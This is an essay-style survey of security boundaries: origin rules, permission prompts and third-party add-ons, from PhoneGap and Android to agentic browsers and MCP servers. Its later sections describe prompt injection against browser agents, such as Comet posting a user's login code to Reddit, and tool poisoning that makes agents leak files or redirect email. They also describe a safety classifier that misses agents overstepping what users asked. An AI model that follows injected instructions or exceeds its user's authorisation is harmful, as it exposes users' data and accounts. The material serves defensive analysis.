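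Morbs blocked the attacks that the team ran against it on Android. Each check took 0.219 milliseconds on average, adding 0.03 to 0.52 percent to the communication time, and 20 popular free apps worked as before. A phone can therefore label messages with almost no delay. The team built Morbs only for Android and never ran the iPhone repairs. Because the trial used only 20 unmodified apps, it couldn't show whether thousands of app developers would write correct lists.

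### Web pages with a phone's permissions

Apps built with PhoneGap had a same-origin policy because they ran their web pages in an embedded browser. Georgiev, Jana and Shmatikov (2014), in *Breaking and Fixing Origin-Based Access Control in Hybrid Web/Mobile Application Frameworks*, showed that this policy did not extend beyond that browser. Local code had added the bridge that let web pages use the phone's functions, so the bridge had no web origin. Scripts from any origin could therefore call it and use all the app's permissions.

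Suppose a bus timetable app shows an advertisement in a frame with its own origin, so the embedded browser stops the advertisement's scripts from reading the rest of the page. The user has let the app use the phone's location, but nobody has agreed to share it with the advertiser. The advertisement's script can still get the location by calling the bridge, the interface that gives web code in the app access to phone functions. The browser's origin rule and the phone's app permission both work as designed, but neither controls which origins can use the bridge. In Chrome, by contrast, when a site requests the camera, the user sees a dialog that names the site.

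The barcode scanner in Jin and colleagues' study was vulnerable because its programmers displayed text unsafely, but here the app's programmers may have made no mistake. They relied on PhoneGap, which let developers list the websites allowed to use the bridge. Some parts of PhoneGap were meant to enforce this list by blocking everything from other sites. That would have removed the advertisements that fund many free apps, and it was unreliable because of errors in the code that compared addresses with the list. PhoneGap also had several bridges and let a script choose between them, so an attacker needed only one that was unguarded.

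To see how many apps this affected, the researchers collected 128,000 free Android apps in early 2013 and found 7,167 that used PhoneGap. They classed 3,328 of these as potentially vulnerable because they included content from at least one outside site over an unencrypted connection. Each of 407 apps made the user's precise location available to 20 or more outside sites, and 20 apps did the same with the contact list. These site counts are probably too low, since the survey tool followed links only one page deep. The researchers injected test scripts into a random sample of the potentially vulnerable apps and confirmed that the scripts reached the phone's resources. The survey measured exposure and doesn't show that any advertiser took advantage of it.

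The repair, NoFrak, is a patch to PhoneGap based on capabilities, the kind of token Hardy had preferred for the Tymshare compiler. Outside content still loads, but it can't use the bridge unless the developer has authorised its site. Existing apps need no changes. Like Morbs, NoFrak passes origin information across a boundary where the platform had dropped it.

### Checking certificates without a browser

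A program must make two main checks on a server's certificate: that a recognised authority has vouched for it, directly or through a chain of other authorities, and that it names the server the program meant to reach. A program that skips the second check will accept a genuine certificate that belongs to somebody else. An attacker on the network path between the program and the server, such as the operator of a Wi-Fi hotspot, can then pose as a customer's bank and read the customer's password.

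Browsers check the certificate of every secure site, and their makers had spent years fixing faults in those checks. In their 2012 study of software outside the browser, Georgiev and colleagues presented programs with certificates that the programs should have rejected. The researchers had signed some of these themselves, and a legitimate authority had issued another for a domain unrelated to the server. Many programs connected anyway and sent confidential data.

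Besides phone apps, the affected software included Amazon's and PayPal's development kits for online shops, which run on the shop's server and pass customers' payment details to the payment company. It also included the instant messengers Trillian and AIM. All of these programs made secure connections without a browser.

Most of the underlying encryption libraries were correct, but programmers had to choose among confusing options. Amazon's programmers tried to turn on the name check in their PHP payment library by setting an option to "true". The correct value was 2, which was also the default, but the underlying library treated "true" as 1, which turned the check off. PayPal made the same mistake while updating an earlier version that was also broken. A widely used Java interface silently skipped the name check in some configurations, and this was documented only in passing.

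Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults applies here. An app that accepts every certificate works normally when it connects to the genuine server, so ordinary use and testing don't reveal the fault. A developer would notice it only by deliberately giving the app a bad certificate. Georgiev and colleagues thought proper testing would have caught most of the faults. They also wanted libraries to let programmers request a private, authenticated connection with a single request, without handling the low-level settings.

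Fahl, Harbach and colleagues measured the problem on Android in the same year, in *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android*. They scanned 13,500 popular free apps and found potentially unsafe certificate code in 1,074 of them, or 8 percent. In Threatpost's *Research Shows Serious Problems With Android App SSL Implementations*, Jon Oberheide of Duo Security cautioned that many developers include an option to disable the check while debugging, and the released app may never use it. But Fahl's team had also examined 100 apps by hand and intercepted data from 41 of them, so a good deal of the unsafe code did run. Because the team had selected those 100 for closer study, the 41 percent is not an estimate for Android apps in general.

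Certificate checking is also rated "worsened". The fix was simpler than for origins, because phones already had working code for the check, which only had to be made harder to misuse. Android 7, released in 2016, let developers put certificate settings in a configuration file instead of writing the check themselves.

### An agent that browses as the user

An agentic browser has a built-in language model agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. Examples include ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and Google has added an agent based on its Gemini models to Chrome. These browsers still enforce the same-origin policy, which restricts scripts.

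The same-origin policy has never stopped users from moving data between sites themselves. A person can read an account number on one site and type it into another, and the browser treats this as intended. A language model agent operating the browser can do the same. It reads a page, keeps the text in its context and types it into another site, using the logins the browser already holds. No script requests another origin's data, so the browser has no origins to compare.

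Data can leak this way without an attacker. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to summarize a page and enter the summary in a text box on the same page. If the page contains a frame from another site, the summary may include that site's data, which the agent then exposes to the site hosting the page.

An attacker can deliberately make a browser agent leak a user's data. *Agentic Browser Security*, an August 2025 disclosure by Chaikin and Sahib, reported that Perplexity's Comet browser followed instructions hidden in a web page. Both work for Brave, which makes a rival browser and was developing its own agent. Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request. In the demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a Reddit discussion, and a hidden comment there led Comet to look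 up the user's email address, fetch a one-time login code from the user's Gmail and post both as a reply on Reddit. That was enough to take over the user's Perplexity account. The same-origin policy, which Chaikin and Sahib called "effectively useless" in this situation, allowed every step because the user could have performed each one by hand.

Perplexity made a first fix within two days of the report, but Brave retested it and found it incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. After publishing on 20 August, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with attacks of this kind.

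The security firm Trail of Bits attacked several unnamed products, and its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) likens such leaks to CSRF. In both, the browser attaches the user's cookies to requests that someone else instigated. The comparison is fair but understates the danger, because the attacker in ordinary CSRF can't read the reply, whereas an agent reads it and can pass it on. The standard defence also fails, because a misled agent opens the bank's own form, which contains the right token, and submits it. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out that other browser protections, such as requiring a click before a pop-up or showing the site's address, also assume that the user performs each action and sees each page.

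In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products in January and February 2026 and found no common rule for what the agents could read. Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet all read frames from other origins. Brave, Edge and Firefox didn't read even same-origin frames, but Edge's agent was the only one that freely read other tabs from any origin.

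The researchers demonstrated cross-origin data theft in Atlas's agent mode. The other three products that read frames refused the simple instructions placed on a page, and the researchers didn't try cleverer ones. They concluded that in such browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Brave, Google and Microsoft responded to the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. These products change quickly, so any of these results may be out of date.

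An agent's memory can also carry information from one site into its dealings with another. Several of the agents used information from earlier pages in later conversations, so a user who asked for their bank's phone number could get a false one that the agent had read on a site posing as the bank. This needs no injected instruction, so better resistance to prompt injection wouldn't prevent it.

The software around the model can also have the same flaw as the phone systems. Lee, Keum and colleagues (2026), in *Site Isolation is Dead*, examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven browser extensions with agents. These programs run the agent in a separate process from the web pages and pass messages between the two. None of the nine properly verified that a message containing the user's request had come from the user. A page that had taken over its own process could therefore give the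 agent orders in the user's name. It could also read stored conversations and the keys to the user's model account.

Such an attacker first needs a serious bug in the browser. Lee and colleagues found that Chrome had at least one suitable bug every two months on average between 2023 and 2025. Browsers separate their processes so that such a bug affects only one site. This flaw at least has a conventional fix, which is to check where each request came from before the agent acts on it.

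### Rebuilding the labels

Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents and proposes a strict rule. The browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. While the list is empty, the agent can send requests anywhere. Once the list contains one origin, the agent can send requests only to that origin. With two or more, it can send none, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model. Ordinary software can enforce this rule without relying on the model. But the rule would block tasks people want agents to do, such as collecting ingredients from a recipe site and then filling a basket at a grocer's.

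*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's "Agent Origin Sets", which let an agent work across several sites but only those relevant to its task. A gating function that isn't exposed to untrusted web content decides which sites the agent may only read and which it may also click and type in. The browser doesn't pass frames from any other site to the model. A hostile page that fools the agent can then move data only among the permitted sites.

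The protection depends heavily on how well the gate determines relevance, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how the gate does this or how it would perform against hostile input. The first version was also simpler than the full design and tracked only the sites where the agent could act. This is consistent with their finding, some weeks later, that Gemini in Chrome read frames from other origins.

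The system most similar to Morbs is SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into an open-source agentic browser. SOPGuard labels data with its origin when the agent reads it, and applies the same label to anything the model writes from that data. Before the agent enters text on a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin, and if they differ, it asks the user. In the team's own tests, SOPGuard eliminated violations of the same-origin policy and increased running time by 2.07 to 5.79 percent.

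That is strong evidence that software can enforce origin rules on an agent. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that these are the wrong rules. Keeping data within one origin isn't enough to protect it, because an agent could copy a customer's private details into a public review on the same shop's site. Nor is it always necessary, because a user may want the agent to gather laptop specifications from several shops and put them in a note-taking site. Scripts rarely had good reason to move data between sites without the sites' cooperation, so a blanket ban did little harm, but agents move data this way as part of their normal work.

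SPIDES therefore has a website's operator label parts of each page separately, to show whether the operator vouches for each part and who may read it. On a shop's page, for example, the product name is labeled as trusted, a customer's review as untrusted, and the saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. The agent receives the page with placeholders in place of the review and the card number. A separate model without tools can process the hidden text, as in the dual-LLM design. The agent may also read the hidden text itself, but the restrictions on that text then apply to the agent's context and limit what it can do next without approval.

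Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites to test the idea, with 56 legitimate tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker dictates the output of any model that has read untrusted text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while between 53.2 and 73.2 percent succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. The comparison is slightly unfair to SOPGuard because some attacks stayed within a single origin, and SOPGuard was not designed to stop those. SPIDES completed between 67.1 and 86.1 percent of the legitimate tasks.

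The researchers had supplied complete and correct labels for these 28 sites, but real websites have none. Only a site's operator can say which parts of a page are private or come from strangers, and the operator gains little from labeling them until many visitors use agents that read the labels. On a site the user trusts, SPIDES also treats unmarked content as trustworthy and public by default. If the shop forgets to mark its reviews, the agent will read them as the shop's own words, and nobody will get an error message. Distrusting unmarked content would be safer and would follow Saltzer and Schroeder, but it would cause constant interruptions until websites added the labels.

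The proposed WebMCP standard, which would let web pages offer tools directly to agents, has a related gap. A page often runs scripts from several companies under one origin, so the origin doesn't identify who supplied a tool. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) binds each tool to the party that registered it, and reports that this cut the success rate of attempts to overwrite or revoke another party's tools from 100 percent to zero.

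Developers can rebuild origin labels for agents, but the labels can't do as much as they did for scripts or phone messages. An intent has one creator and usually one proper recipient. A sentence that a model writes after reading five pages may draw on all of them, so a cautious system has to give it all five labels. As the agent works, labels accumulate and it can send data to fewer places. That is tolerable for a task confined to a few known sites, and Chrome's sets are a sensible start. In open-ended browsing, software can't infer from labels alone whether the user wanted a particular transfer. SOPGuard and SPIDES both ask the user about cases they can't settle.

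## Asking the user for permission

Users usually know what they want, so designers on every platform have fallen back on asking them when the software can't determine it. This worked poorly even before smartphones, because people clicked through warnings without reading them. Android, smart contract wallets and coding agents all still came to depend on approval dialogs.

### Android's list of permissions

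An Android app needs permission to use the camera or read the contact list. Before Android 6.0, a user who pressed "Download" in Google's store saw a list of the permissions the app requested, and could either accept them all or cancel the installation. Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied whether people read Android's permissions page. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps, and 17.5 percent reported looking at the permissions the last time they installed something. People tend to overstate their caution in surveys, so a month later the researchers observed 25 other users in a coffee shop. They asked each person to install a shopping coupon app on their own phone and didn't mention security. Of the 24 who had installed an app without help before, 4 looked at the permissions,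 10 knew about the list but didn't look, and 10 didn't know it existed. Two of those last ten had mistaken the page for legal terms of use.

Three of the people who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. A likely reason is that they had grown used to seeing it, since about 90 percent of apps showed one.

The survey also asked each person three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, and only 8 of 302 people (2.6 percent) got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones. About half the answers contained at least one correct choice. Android's wording probably caused some of the mistakes. Permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let an app make calls.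 Even the researchers had misjudged the camera permission. After writing their question about it, they discovered that any app could view and edit the phone's photos without asking for permission.

Some people did use the permissions list. Five of the 25 people in the coffee shop could describe cancelling an installation because of an app's permissions, and six had learned about permissions from reviews. Felt and colleagues called the system neither a total success nor a complete failure, and suggested that a careful minority might protect everyone else by writing reviews.

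### What apps did while nobody was looking

Even a careful reader of the list would have learned little about what an app needed. Acar and colleagues cite one study that found 30 percent of apps requested unnecessary permissions, violating least privilege, and another that put the figure at 44.8 percent. This was partly because Android's documentation didn't identify every function that needed a permission and sometimes named the wrong permission. An app failed if its developer requested too few permissions, but requesting too many caused no visible problem.

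From 2012, Apple's iPhones instead asked for a permission when an app first tried to use it, so that the user could see what the request was for. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, tested whether users would be able to see this in practice. They modified Android to record every use of a permission, and in late 2014 they gave phones with this system to 36 people, who used them as their main phones for a week.

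The phones logged 27 million requests. In 75.1 percent of them, the user had no visible sign that the app was running, and 60 percent came while the screen was off. The most frequent request was a harmless check of whether the phone was online, which occurred about once every three seconds. But apps also obtained each person's location 4,639 times a day on average, 3,881 of them invisibly. Android displayed an icon when an app used the GPS sensor, but apps mostly used other sources, such as cell towers, nearby Wi-Fi networks or a location the phone had already stored, so the icon appeared for only 0.04 percent of location requests.

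At the end of the week, participants saw screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used a sensitive permission. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one request, and the group would have blocked 35 percent of the 423 requests it reviewed. One participant couldn't see why an alarm clock app needed their location.

Asking users every time an app used a permission was impractical. Earlier research had identified 12 permissions worth a prompt, and apps used those about once every 20 seconds. But if the phone asks only the first time, someone who lets an app use their location to find a restaurant may not realise that it can keep doing so overnight. Wijesekera and colleagues therefore wanted software that would predict which requests a user would find surprising and ask only about those.

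The study was small, and its participants gave their opinions afterwards, when refusing would not have meant losing a feature they wanted. The 35 percent figure therefore measures discomfort, and people might refuse less often in practice.

### Fewer and narrower questions

Acar and colleagues concluded in 2016 that permission dialogs for end users "should be removed entirely". They thought these dialogs had failed, like earlier warning messages, because people clicked through them or misunderstood their purpose. They preferred software that would work out an app's permissions from its description, its category and similar apps. They suggested controlling where data goes as well as who may read it.

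Google kept the dialogs but changed them considerably. Mayrhofer and colleagues explain that Android stopped asking at installation because users weren't equipped to decide then. Later versions added narrower choices. *I do (not) need that Feature!* (Prange, Knierim and colleagues, 2024), a study of how people manage permissions, lists some of them.

| Android version | Change |
|---|---|
| 6.0 (2015) | The system asks about sensitive permissions while the app is in use, and the user can withdraw them later |
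| 10 | The user can allow access to location only while using the app |
| 11 | The user can grant some permissions for one occasion, and the system withdraws permissions from unused apps |
| 12 | A dashboard shows which apps have access to which sensors and data |

Android also removed some permission prompts. It grants low-risk permissions automatically. Apps can't prompt for some of the riskiest ones, such as installing other software, so the user has to find the switch in the phone's settings. When an app needs one phone number, it can open a contact picker, and it receives only the contact the user taps. Choosing the contact is part of the task, so the user gives permission without answering a separate question. Mayrhofer and colleagues state the general rule that the system must not "offload a difficult problem onto the user".

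The largest study of the newer prompts suggests that people do use them to distinguish between requests. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days each and recorded about 36,000 decisions on their own phones. Participants refused 16.7 percent of requests, close to the 16 percent in an earlier American study. They refused 12.2 percent of the requests they had expected and 26.9 percent of those that surprised them. On Android 10, two thirds of those who allowed access to their location limited it to when they were using the app.

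Users refused 7.1 percent of permission requests that came with an explanation from the developer and 15.4 percent of those that came without one. The lower rate is an improvement only if the explanations are accurate, and earlier research found that many were not.

Users still understood permissions poorly. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) asked people to identify what an app could do after they accepted various prompts. Only 6.1 percent got the scope of the permissions right. For example, accepting a prompt to let Snapchat "make and manage phone calls" also let it read the phone's unique identification number. The 6.1 percent isn't comparable with the 2.6 percent from 2011 because the questions were different, but both figures are very low.

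Apps built for earlier versions of Android also undermined the change, because Android kept them working by still granting them all their permissions at installation. Shen and colleagues collected data from 4,636 phones in 2018, three years after the new prompts arrived, and found at least one such app on 61.8 percent of them.

People rarely go back and change their permission decisions. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) reports that 57.9 percent of the phone users it studied had never removed a permission, because they saw no reason to, didn't know how or hadn't thought of it. Prange and colleagues monitored the phones of 132 people, mostly young Europeans, for two weeks. People mainly withdrew permissions from apps they rarely used, or permissions that weren't essential to what the app did, and they often withdrew several in a short time. Android may have made some of these withdrawals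 automatically, which makes sense for a task that most people never do themselves.

Acar and colleagues were right about the permission list shown at installation, but their conclusion is too broad for the prompts that replaced it. Everyone who uses the feature sees the prompt, and people refuse surprising requests twice as often as expected ones. Still, the prompts leave most users unaware of what they are agreeing to. The pickers and the automatic withdrawal of permissions avoid that problem and are closer to what Acar and colleagues wanted than to the original dialogs.

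### The transaction Bybit's signers approved

Smart contracts brought back the consent dialog, with harsher consequences for mistakes. A wallet is a program or device that holds the secret key to someone's money. When a website proposes a transaction, the wallet displays it and asks the owner to sign. The blockchain checks that the signature is valid but cannot check whether the owner understood the transaction. Unlike an Android permission, a signature cannot be withdrawn after the transaction has gone through.

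On 21 February 2025, thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars' worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea five days later. Bybit kept the ether in a smart contract that required signatures from several people, and the signers believed they were approving a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, wrote on the day of the theft that all the signers had seen the correct destination, on a page at the correct web address. The message they signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet, which let the thieves empty it.

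The page belonged to Safe, which made the wallet software. Safe reported that the attackers got in by compromising one of its developers' computers. Sygnia, a security firm that investigated for Bybit, found that the attackers had altered the JavaScript that Safe's website sent to users. The altered code changed only transactions from particular wallets, including Bybit's, so other customers had no reason to notice anything. About two minutes after the theft, the attackers put a clean version back.

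Requiring several signatures is a form of separation of privilege, which assumes that an attacker has to fool each keyholder separately. Bybit's signers held separate keys but relied on the same website to show them what they were signing, so one change to the site fooled them all.

Hardware signing devices are meant to show the transaction on a screen that the website can't control. But for complicated smart contract calls, they have often shown only raw data or a long string of characters that identifies the transaction, so the signer still has to trust the website's description.

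Android users often ignored accurate information, but reading Safe's page more carefully would not have saved Bybit, because the page misrepresented the transaction. The theft was a much larger version of W3C's example of the 10-dollar payment. Misinformed consent is a worse problem with smart contracts because users have more trouble reading the request and can't undo a mistake. A better prompt would have to explain the transaction in plain terms on a device that doesn't depend on the website. The wallet contract could also impose a delay before its own program is replaced, which would give the signers time to notice.

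### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. By default, it originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Developers therefore couldn't leave it to work on a large task unattended.

Users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the system that has since replaced most of those prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 percent. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most commands are routine and a developer who read every one might still accept nearly all of them.

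Anthropic measured attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

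That drop resembles the habit that Felt and colleagues suspected on Android. But the testers worked in an environment made for the study, where a mistake could not damage their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Differences between testers could also explain some of the drop, since those who approve everything quickly get through more prompts.

Claude Code's users had also found ways to avoid the questions. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks. The checks don't protect people who switch them off, so Anthropic had a practical reason to look for an alternative, even a weaker one, that users would leave on.

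Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, sorts actions by how much damage they could do:

1. Reading and searching files goes ahead without a check.
2. So does editing files inside the project, because the developer can review and reverse those changes later.
3. A classifier, which is a second language model, examines most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower pass then reasons about what the first one flagged.
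4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive web pages or other tool results, which keeps most injected instructions away from it. This applies the dual-LLM design's separation of untrusted text from control to the classifier. A separate filter checks what the agent reads for injected instructions.

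The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for more than it covered. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes to a program doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. This problem is similar to the first-use problem on phones, because the classifier also has to determine how far an earlier permission extends.

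In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have approved actions manually when the work was riskier. All these figures come from a company that sells the agent and benefits when people let it run longer.

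Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try prompt injection on several agents. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But even without auto mode, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so nearly all of the resistance in this test came from the models themselves. Automatic review made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

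Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. The change replaced a human check, which often failed, with an automated one that fails less often in these tests but offers no guarantee. Willison's objection to injection filters applies here too, since an attacker can keep trying. Least privilege therefore still matters. An agent that has no password for the production database can't delete the data, even if a tired developer or the classifier wrongly approves the deletion.

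Permission prompts for agents have the same flaw as those on earlier platforms. A dangerous action still depends on the user's approval, and after enough prompts many users approve without checking.

### Where a prompt still makes sense

The same data provide the best argument for keeping some prompts. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of requests to run individual commands. The rejections show that the same users will read a proposal and disagree with it. They don't measure how well people spot danger, because rejecting a plan often just means wanting the job done differently. Plans come up less often than commands and describe the work in terms the user cares about.

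According to Acar and colleagues, Adrienne Porter Felt and other researchers had proposed a similar system for phones. It would automatically grant minor permissions whose effects could be reversed. When the user started the action, it would build the permission into the controls they were already using, as the contact picker does. It would show confirmation dialogs only for requests that came from the app, needed an immediate answer and gave the user nothing to adjust. The dialogs would then be rare enough that people might still read them.

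Asking for permission is most useful before irreversible actions. If an agent edits a file in a project with a saved history, the developer can inspect the result and restore the old version, so asking first adds little. But if the agent deletes a production database or moves an exchange's reserves, reviewing the action afterwards may be too late. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review an agent's high-stakes changes to production systems.

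Bybit's transfer was important and irreversible, so it was right to ask people to approve it. But the approvers also needed an accurate, readable description of the transfer from a source the attacker didn't control. Without such a description, people have no real chance to refuse, even though the prompt can record that they agreed.

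## Vetting code from third parties

People also give consent when they install an add-on, and that consent covers far more than one transfer or command. It allows a stranger's code to run for months or years, usually along with whatever the stranger adds later. Platforms depend on add-ons because no company can write every program its customers want. But an add-on often runs with the full authority of the program that loaded it, so somebody has to work out beforehand which add-ons are safe.

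### What central stores changed

Android users get most of their apps from one store, whereas desktop users collected programs from many websites and discs. According to Acar and colleagues, having one store let Google test an app before anyone installed it and let developers send a corrected version to every user at once. Google's tests included examining an app's code and running it, but they didn't cover careless programming, such as the broken certificate checks that Fahl's team found in many apps.

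Android developers also sign each app with a cryptographic key. They make these keys themselves and no authority vouches for them, so a signature shows only that an update comes from whoever signed the version already on the phone, not who wrote the app. This stops a stranger from replacing an installed app, but it doesn't protect someone installing the app for the first time. Anybody could take a popular app, change it, sign the result with a new key and submit it to a store.

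Nearly all the relevant studies that Acar and colleagues reviewed found a noticeable number of repackaged apps, which are altered copies of other developers' apps, in the markets. Some carried malware, but in the vast majority the copyist had only redirected the advertising income, for instance by replacing the original developer's advertising account with another. This harmed the developer, and the app's users might never notice. A store that tests only for harm to users would accept such an app, so stores also have to look for copies, including copies of apps from other stores.

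Some developers and publishers weakened the signatures by signing many apps with the same key, in one case as many as 25,000. Android had no effective way to revoke a key, so anyone who stole that key could have signed updates for all of those apps.

### Advertising code with the app's permissions

Store review treats an app as the work of one developer, but more than half of Android apps included advertising code from another company. The developer builds this code into the app as a library, and Android treats the two as a single program, so if the user lets a map app read the phone's location, the advertising library can read it too. Acar and colleagues cite research on libraries that collected private information, and on others that downloaded more code in ways that let an attacker tamper with it. The developer could also fake clicks on advertisements to collect money from the advertising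 network.

On the web, a site can confine an advertisement to a frame with the advertiser's own origin. Many sites instead load advertisers' scripts directly into their pages, which gives those scripts the site's origin and access to all its data. Android gave app developers no equivalent to this frame. Two research systems, AdDroid and AdSplit, showed that advertising code could run in a separate process, and in 2016 Acar and colleagues were still urging platform developers to adopt the idea.

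### A description that the model reads

An app's description in a store is there to persuade a person, and the phone ignores it. An agent's add-ons have descriptions too, but the model reads them and acts on them. Suppose a user wants to give an agent a calculator, which a stranger offers as an MCP server:

1. The user adds the server to an application that runs the agent, such as the code editor Cursor.
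2. The application asks the server what tools it has. The server replies with each tool's name, its inputs and a description in ordinary English.
3. The application puts the descriptions from every connected server into the model's context, next to the user's request.
4. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, and the application runs it.

The model needs the calculator tool's description to determine when to use it. The server's author writes that description and can add an instruction to it, such as to read a private file first and include its contents in one of the calculator's inputs. If the model follows the instruction, the file's contents go to the author's server, even if the calculator's code is correct.

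Invariant Labs, a security company, named this attack "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) and demonstrated it on Cursor. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but even its expanded dialog didn't show the whole input, so the user couldn't see the stolen key in it. Invariant Labs traced the problem to MCP's security model, which assumes that tool descriptions can be trusted.

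How often the attack worked depended mostly on the model. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) tested it on four applications with up to three models each, running every combination five times. When the poisoned description told the model to use one of the application's own tools, such as its file reader, the attack succeeded every time in seven of the ten combinations. The other three used GPT-4o, which often ignored the added instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes followed the instruction even after identifying it as abnormal in its displayed reasoning. These models are from 2025, and Anthropic's figures for its latest models suggest that resistance to injected text has improved a great deal since then.

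A poisoned tool can do harm without being run. The model reads all the tool descriptions in one context, so text in a calculator tool's description can change how it uses an email tool from a different, trusted server. Invariant Labs used this to redirect a user's email to another address, as did Li and Gao. The user's record then shows only that the trusted tool was used.

A skill depends on its text even more, since it may contain no code. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) explain that a skill only describes how to reach a goal, and the model decides at run time which tools to call. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions when the model, task or surrounding text changes. They also point out that people often mistake a skill for a program with fixed steps.

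A code scanner can miss a harmful add-on for a language model agent. The scanner looks for dangerous operations in a program, but here the harm comes from an English instruction to do something the agent already does for legitimate reasons, such as reading a file or sending a message. A test run isn't conclusive either, because an add-on that behaved well in the test may behave differently for the next user.

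Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection, but the best defences against prompt injection don't work well against it. The dual-LLM design keeps untrusted text away from the model that has the tools. But that model has to read a tool's description to know when to use it, and a skill is useless unless the agent follows its instructions. Both kinds of text have to reach the model as trusted input, so someone has to vet them first.

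### What the MCP listings contain

Judging the text is a large job, and many of the listings are barely worth the effort. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 17,630 entries from six MCP marketplaces over 14 days. After they discarded duplicates, placeholders, inactive copies and projects without working code, 8,401 entries remained, of which 8,060 were servers and 341 were client programs. In one of the largest marketplaces, only 26.4 percent of the server entries passed this filter.

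Of the servers that remained, 40.9 percent had received an update in the previous 90 days, and 21.9 percent had been inactive for more than a year. Anthropic had published MCP less than a year before the study appeared, so the filter probably let through some older projects that had little to do with MCP.

Li and Gao looked for ways an attacker could take over existing listings on six server registries. They counted 67,057 servers in June and July 2025, but this total adds up each registry's listings, so popular servers are presumably counted several times. Most registries only link to code on GitHub, and GitHub lets anyone claim the name of a deleted account after 90 days. They found 212 listings whose owners had deleted their accounts, and 304 more that an attacker could take over because the owner had changed names. Whoever claimed the old name could put up a new server under a listing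 that users already knew. On one registry, nine developers had also pasted their own GitHub access keys into the public setup examples, and five of the keys still worked.

A listing can also change without any hijacking. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole official MCP registry, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records in August 2026. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared the description, the software packages and the web address of any remote server from each version to the next.

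| What changed between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Anything on the three points | 51.1 percent |
| The meaning or destination, under unchanged identifiers | 40.6 percent |
| The host of the remote server, under the same registry name | 4.2 percent (370 servers) |

The middle row counts any rewritten description, including one with a corrected typo, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The last row matters more, because a user who approved one of those 370 servers might now be sending data to a different machine, and MCP doesn't notify the user's software of the move. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

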